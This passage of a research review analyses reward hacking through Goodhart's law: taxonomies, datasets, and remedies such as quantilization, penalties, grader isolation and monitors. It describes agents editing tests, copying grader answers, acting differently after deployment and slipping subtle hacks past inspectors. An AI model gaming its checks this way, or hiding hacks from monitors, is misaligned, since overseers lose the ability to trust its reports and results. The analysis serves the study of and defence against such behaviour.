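Some of the overlap disappears if we treat the regressional, extremal and causal variants as descriptions of how the link between M and G broke in a given hack, and the adversarial variant as a description of who broke it and why.

| How the link breaks | The designer or training algorithm breaks it | The policy breaks it from habit or for reward | The policy breaks it for a separate goal |
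|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The designer releases the model that got luckiest on unreliable tests | The agent tries many versions and keeps the luckiest | The agent retries unreliable tests only for patches that preserve its own access |
| Extremal | The algorithm favors answers far longer than any the reward model learned from | The agent submits a table of memorized test outputs | The agent behaves well in training and differently once deployed |
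| Causal | The designer deletes failing tests to report progress | The agent edits tests because edits have earned reward | The agent edits tests so that the designer will deploy it |

The table lets people who disagree about the agent's motives still agree that editing the tests is causal. The teacher who raises a pupil's grade is also in the causal row, whether the teacher is the regulator or an employee paid by results. The table also clarifies the dispute over what makes a policy an adversary. The definition that requires a separate goal covers the whole last column, while the definition based on manipulating the proxy covers mainly the causal row, whatever the policy's motive.

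A hack can still fit more than one row of the table. The agent that reruns an unreliable test 50 times, for example, belongs in both the regressional and the causal row. The boundaries between rows are still vague because they depend on what counts as familiar and on which parts of the world belong to the grader. The memorized test outputs are extremal only if we treat the submitted program as separate from the scoring process. The boundary between the last two columns is also vague, since a policy can develop a goal gradually.

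Some researchers would drop one of the two questions. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* needs only the rows, because it attributes the gap to the proxy and not to anyone's intent. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* would merge the rows, because it treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about a causal diagram. It argues that someone who knew exactly how their interventions, the target and the measurements were related would in principle know enough to choose the best intervention, so only ignorance or limited computing power could cause a Goodhart problem.

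When an agent edits its tests, that account fits the designer better than the agent, because the agent may not be mistaken about anything. To apply the account, we have to say whose beliefs were wrong, which raises the question of who broke the link again.

### How recent datasets label hacks

Researchers who collect examples of reward hacking have mostly made up their own categories instead of using the four variants. Several of these collections allow a hack to have more than one label. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), the collection of command-line hacks that Belenky and colleagues later studied, uses eleven categories. Its counts add up to 6,447 labels for 3,632 hacks, or about 1.8 each. Most of the categories describe a method, such as replacing a system tool or reading the answer key. But one, which covers 38 hacks, is for agents that present an exploit as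 legitimate behavior, which an agent could do with any method.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) uses 54 categories for 517 records of coding sessions. About 39% of the records contain several types of hack, and the most common combination is changing the tests and targeting particular test cases. If the 39% is a share of all 517 records, including the 249 without hacks, then about three-quarters of the hacked records contain several types. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of reviewed records of agents at work. It also allows several labels per run, and METR warns that the label counts therefore don't add up to the number of runs.

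Other datasets use one label per example, which makes counting easier but forces some arbitrary choices. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) merges eleven datasets and assigns each of 92,761 rows to one of six categories. Interfering with tests can fall into three of them. Modifying a test is "evaluation gaming", changing the timeout or patching the test runner is "environment exploitation", and replacing the function that checks the answer is "reward tampering". The checking function may well be in the test file, so two edits to the same file can get different labels. If the agent also hides what it did, "deception" fits too. *SimHack* assigns each attempt to one of three classes (hack, correct or other), and a working program counts as correct only if it isn't also a hack.

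Categories can overlap even in their definitions. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists reward tampering and wireheading as two of its six categories. It defines reward tampering as directly manipulating the reward signal or how it is computed, and gives directly modifying the reward signal as an example of wireheading.

People seem to agree more about whether something is a hack than about what kind it is. To check 305 of their labels, Jiang and colleagues had a person classify the same cases without seeing the labels, using a language model to help read the code. The person agreed with 97.0% of the labels on whether the agent had taken a shortcut, but with only 78.5% on the exact category. Many of the disagreements were about whether an agent had tampered with the tests or bypassed the evaluation, which is close to the question of where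 the grader ends. *Incident-Arena* (2026) similarly reports that four AI judges agreed more about how to rank attempts by suspiciousness than about which category they belonged to.

Deshpande and colleagues found no such drop. Agreement between their annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.78 for whether a record contained a hack and 0.82 for the type. One reason may be that a language model wrote each hacked record to illustrate a particular type, which probably made the types easier to recognize than they would be in real work. Even so, the human reviewers rejected more of the records in subjective categories, such as manipulating how a program runs.

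The instructions for labeling transcripts in *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* include an option to flag a transcript as a "tough call". A similar flag would help with vague cases among the four variants, because a forced choice between extremal and causal hides whether the case was clear or the choice was arbitrary.

The datasets also differ from the four variants in what they count. Jiang and colleagues label a shortcut whether or not it works, and record its success separately. An agent that empties the test file but still fails has taken a shortcut without raising M. In 150 attempts, the agent took a shortcut and the program still passed the hidden tests, usually because the agent had added special cases for the visible examples to a program that already worked. M and G were both high in these attempts, so there was no Goodhart effect to classify, although the designer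 would want to discourage the shortcut.

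## What depends on which variant a hack is assigned to?

Assigning a hack to a variant is useful in practice if it helps a designer choose a remedy. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests different remedies for each variant. The assignment could also affect predictions about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, since people on both sides can cite the record of reward hacking.

### Remedies for each variant

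When a failure is purely regressional, Garrabrant advises still choosing the option with the highest proxy M, but expecting the goal G to be lower than M and looking for a less noisy proxy. If G and the noise are both normal with variance 1, an option with M = 4 has an expected G of 2. Cutting the noise variance to 0.25 raises the expected G to 3.2. A second proxy with independent error would reveal the overestimate, because the same option would average only 2 on it. Researchers do something similar when they test a trained model on held-out data.

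Demski and Garrabrant suggest using Bayesian estimates, which combine a measurement with prior knowledge about G and the noise. These estimates can change which option is chosen, as well as the forecast of its G. Suppose G is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is always off by 10, in either direction with equal chance. An option that scores 12 almost certainly has a G of 2, while one that scores −7 almost certainly has a G of 3, so the lower-scoring option is almost certainly better. But the method needs a good model of the noise, and the calculation is often too hard to do.

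A designer who put a pass down to luck when the agent had edited the tests would waste money on reruns, since the program would pass the edited tests every time. A second proxy, such as a hidden set of tests, would still help, because a program that passes only with the edits will probably fail it.

For extremal failures, Garrabrant recommends regularization, such as a penalty for moving away from familiar behavior, or quantilization. A quantilizer draws options from a distribution the designer trusts, keeps the fraction f that M ranks highest, and picks one of those at random. If M overestimates G by at most c on average under the trusted distribution, it overestimates the quantilizer's choice by at most c/f on average. The error reaches this limit only if all the overestimation lies in the top fraction. With c = 0.01, the limit is 0.1 when the quantilizer keeps the top 10% and 1 when it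 keeps the top 1%.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related bound for an agent that first visits every state, then stays in one chosen at random from those with high observed reward. Suppose there are 100 states with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for one state whose true reward is 0 but whose observed reward is 1. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may stay in that state forever. If the agent instead chooses randomly among states with an observed reward of at least 0.9, about ten of those states have accurate rewards, and its expected true reward is about 0.86. The bound guarantees at least 0.81.

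Both results depend on bad options being rare among those that look good. If a coding agent occasionally edits its tests, those attempts make up a small share of the passes on easy tasks but most of the passes on tasks it almost never solves honestly. A designer who labeled the hack extremal and relied on quantilization would therefore get good protection on easy tasks and almost none on hard ones.

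Demski and Garrabrant also point out that nobody has explained where the trusted distribution should come from. A designer who keeps lowering f may see performance improve until the system suddenly fails.

To avoid causal failures, designers can check that the proxy causes the goal before they intervene on it. With a coding agent, they can also block access to the grader and its tests, so the agent can't pass by editing the tests, however hard the task is.

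Demski and Garrabrant describe another way to change the causal structure. An ordinary reward-seeking agent has an incentive to tamper with whatever issues its reward, because doing so could raise the reward. An "observation-utility maximizer" instead uses its current reward function to score the predicted outcomes of its plans. A plan to replace that function then scores poorly unless the function already assigns a high value to the replacement. However, someone still has to specify a good function, and an agent that aims to satisfy people might change what they want.

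Garrabrant offers two weak defences against adversaries. The first is to keep the proxy secret, which may work against weaker adversaries, but he doubts it would work against a superintelligence. The second is to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything. For example, a complicated search for a way to reach Mars might return a plan to build a superintelligence that gets people there and then kills them. If the only criterion is speed, a faster plan without the superintelligence might win. Garrabrant calls this "not a good plan" and notes that the fastest route may involve more acceleration than people can survive.

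Confusing an adversarial failure with an extremal one could do real damage, because the remedy for the first is to optimize harder and for the second to optimize less. Most choices of label matter less. For example, *sudo L7* (2026), which tests coding agents, copies its grading rubric into the agent's container only after the agent has finished. This keeps the rubric secret and out of the agent's reach, so it makes sense under either the causal or the adversarial label.

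Secrecy may not protect against the training algorithm, though. In OpenAI's experiments on overoptimization, the policies could not inspect the reward model, but updates still favored answers that the reward model scored too highly. A policy can learn to exploit a hidden measure if the measure determines its reward often enough.

### Measured effects of penalties and retraining

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested KL penalties, a common form of regularization, at various strengths. At any given KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have. It also raised the proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between M and G. The researchers caution that these results may depend on their training settings, and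 Kwa and colleagues' theorem shows that a KL penalty can fail altogether when M has a heavy tail.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) got better results by changing what they penalized. A KL penalty usually compares the probabilities that two policies assign to each action. But small differences in actions can add up. If an insulin controller gives slightly less each time, for example, the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared how often the policies reached each state and took each action there. They also used the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes behavior that was rare under the starting policy more heavily than KL divergence does.

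The table shows the median true reward in their experiments, where higher numbers are better.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
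| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the tomato task, the robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. That is arguably a causal failure, since the robot changes what it observes without watering the plants. The remedy for extremal failures still worked, presumably because the starting policy spent little time in the sprinkler. However, for each method the table shows the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer who can't measure G would have trouble finding.

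Retraining the reward model is another way to keep a policy's outputs close to the data the reward model was trained on. According to the OpenAI paper's formula, retraining helps only with the β term, so it mainly addresses extremal failures rather than regressional ones. The gain grows with the logarithm of the number of retraining rounds, so going from nine rounds to ten adds only about 15% as much as going from one to two.

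Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of retraining over four rounds. They trained a small language model, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each round they collected new comparisons of the policy's answers, trained a new reward model and optimized the policy against it. Overoptimization tended to fall with each round, but the gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and every design still showed a little overoptimization after the fourth. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting from the original policy each round was also fairly safe, while policies carried over from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

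The shrinking gains resemble the logarithm in the OpenAI formula, but Wolf and colleagues ran a full course of training in every round instead of dividing a run of fixed length, so their experiment does not test the formula directly. The remaining overoptimization is also not necessarily regressional, because each new reward model was trained on the previous policy's answers and the next policy could produce answers unlike those.

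### Isolating and monitoring the grader

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking a shortcut. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain records. Instead, it copied the answers from a file meant only for the grader. When Thaman removed access to that folder, o3 did the search honestly. Across the benchmark, simple changes of this kind cut the rate of hacking from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, hiding the tests made honest work worse. This is probably because programmers use tests to find their mistakes, while searching a log doesn't require the grader's answers.

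Other graders are harder to repair. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a procedure in which one language model agent looks for ways to cheat, another repairs the grader, and a third checks that legitimate solutions still pass. The procedure reduced the success rate of attacks from 62% to zero on KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics processors, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench. The causal label may fit many of the attacks in both sets, but it doesn't predict how well the repairs will work.

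*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a similar procedure to prepare training tasks, continuing until the attacking agent found no more exploits. A more capable policy might still find some. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* found that repairs made with weaker models also reduced successful attacks by stronger agents that were not used in the repairs, which is somewhat reassuring.

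Isolation can stop a hack from working without stopping the agent from trying it. *FrogNano* (2026) therefore records separately whether a hack was present and whether it could have affected the reward. If an agent weakens a test that the grader will overwrite, the hack is present but ineffective. Overwriting the test removes the causal failure, but the attempt is still relevant to how the agent might behave with a grader that doesn't overwrite it. Further training may not remove the habit, since an agent that repairs the program and also weakens the test still earns full reward.

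Many designers add a monitor. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each patch in a separate environment, then having another model inspect the patches that passed. Patches flagged as successful hacks received no reward. This discourages hacks the inspector can recognize, but it may favor others. Suppose the inspector catches 95% of blatant hacks and 20% of subtle ones. Subtle hacks then earn an average reward of 0.8 out of 1, which is more than honest work earns on any task the agent solves less than 80% of the time.

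This pressure exists whether or not the policy knows about the inspector. For example, Google accidentally penalized written reasoning, which made unmentioned hacks more common, though there was no clear evidence of a strategy. A designer who worried about concealment only after classifying a hack as adversarial would miss this.

It is also hard to measure how many hacks a monitor misses. Thaman checked 50 runs that an automated classifier had cleared and found no hacks. With a sample that small, the true rate among cleared runs could still be as high as about 6%, close to the 6.5% rate of detected hacking before the repairs.

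### Arguments about catastrophe

On an optimistic reading, reward hacking is a series of faults in particular graders. The documented cases are mostly extremal or causal, people noticed them, and repairs often worked. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which deliberately gave models access to their evaluator, remarks that restricting an agent's permissions on its tests is generally simpler than changing the model's internal representations. An agent can also drive a boat in circles or habitually edit tests without having a hostile goal. If all reward hacking is like this, better engineering should keep it under control.

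Policies already manipulate measures they understand. On the pessimistic reading, more capable policies will understand more measures and manipulate them better, including measures that designers can't easily isolate. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) applies this to regulations, arguing that training can lead a model to exploit gaps in the rules because doing so earns reward, without anyone asking it to. Designers can't isolate a tax code the way they can copy a test suite to another machine, because people and companies are subject to the same tax rules that the model is exploiting.

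Part of this disagreement is about what "adversarial" means. Optimists can say that current hacks are not adversarial because nobody has shown that they serve a separate, hostile goal. Pessimists can say that adversarial Goodhart is already here because agents rewrite the tests that score them. Both statements can be true of the same agent, and neither definition shows how dangerous a more capable agent would be.

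Other premises depend on evidence, such as the optimistic claim that hacks are visible. That claim is hard to assess from a collection of hacks that people managed to see, because the collection would miss an adversary that waits until testing is over. Demski and Garrabrant also warn against assuming that solving some of the variants solves the rest. These are good reasons not to treat successful repairs as proof of safety, but they aren't evidence that any current policy is waiting for testing to end.

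The evidence on whether more capable models hack more is mixed. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking over time. Models that solved more programming problems generally hacked less, although GPT-5 and o4-mini hacked more on ambiguous problems, of which there were only nine. The paper couldn't rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks. Thaman's results make that more plausible, because models that almost never hacked the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman also compared two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, later trained mainly on examples, hacked in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, later trained with reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9%. Their later training differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

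Under either reading, assigning a hack to one of the four variants doesn't establish whether it will lead to catastrophe. A plan that kills the crew on the way to Mars is disastrous even if the failure is purely extremal, and an adversary that controls nothing important may do little harm. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) observes that earlier work on Goodhart's law, including Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, did not directly address which models would be informative about an extinction-level version of the law. To estimate that risk, we would need to know what a system controls, how quickly people would notice a failure and whether they could reverse it.

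### The case for dropping the labels

If remedies work across variants and the danger depends mostly on other facts, designers might do better without the labels. Several formal definitions of reward hacking don't use them. Skalse and colleagues ask only whether some change of policy would raise M and lower G. They find that almost every useful pair of rewards is hackable, even among policies that come close to the maximum M. Useful exceptions always exist when the set of possible policies is finite, so they suggest limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimization.

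Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is very strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only reversal involves a policy that training would never find, such as one that has a dishwashing robot neglect the dishes and solve climate change.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a definition closer to what designers experience. M must correlate with G in the states and actions of some starting policy, and hacking occurs if a policy optimized for M achieves less G than the starting policy. In their traffic example, G is short commutes and M is average speed, and the two correlate when cars drive much as people do. When optimized for speed, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while other cars waited to join it. This counts as hacking under this definition whether we call it extremal, because such jams were rare, or causal, because the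 cars raised the average speed without shortening commutes.

The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation under the starting policy, ΔM and ΔG the changes in average reward, each measured in standard deviations under that policy, and χ² the chi-squared divergence. Then

ΔG ≥ (1/r) × [ΔM − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

With r = 0.8, ΔM = 2 and χ² = 6.25, G must rise by at least 0.6 standard deviations. If the policy moves further and χ² reaches 25, the lower bound on the change in G falls to −1.25, which no longer guarantees an improvement.

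However, comparing a policy only with its starting point can miss hacks. If G is the number of programs repaired, a coding agent that learns to repair more programs while faking passes on others has raised G, so it isn't reward hacking by this definition. The designer could subtract points from G for fake passes, but would then have to define a fake pass.

Karwowski and colleagues provide a measure that also doesn't use the labels. It is based on the angle between M and G after adjusting for what the environment allows. The angle is zero exactly when M and G rank all policies in the same order. Like the definitions, the measure describes the mismatch but not how it arose.

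In the 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximizing a proxy makes things worse. The paper doesn't argue against the four variants, but it shows how much can be explained without them. In its model, the proxy covers only some of the features that matter, and improving one feature uses resources that could have gone to another. If optimization reaches the state with the highest proxy value, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum.

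For example, let x be happiness and y be beauty. Suppose G = x + y and M = x, neither feature can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing M leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so G is about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each (G = 6), but a small gain for one that started with 2 of each (G = 4). Neth concludes that maximizing a proxy is eventually harmful if the starting point is balanced enough that losing some neglected feature entirely would leave things worse than before.

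Neth's most practical suggestion is to optimize until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing whether G is falling, which is difficult when nobody can measure it well. Neth adds that even a visible fall may have other causes, such as hostile agents or a natural disaster, while optimizing the proxy still does some good.

At that point the four variants become useful again, because a designer who sees G fall needs a list of possible causes. Neth's basic model leaves out uncertainty and strategic interaction, so it gives no reason to check for lucky scores or for an agent exploiting the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the variants overlap but say that "defining them individually is useful". That is enough for a checklist, because a designer can rerun the tests, look for unfamiliar behavior, isolate the grader and vary what the agent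 knows without deciding which label fits best.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* offers another checklist, which sorts hacks by whether they exploit features, representations, the evaluator or the environment. Engineers may find it more convenient because it shows which part of the system to repair, but it has no separate category for luck.
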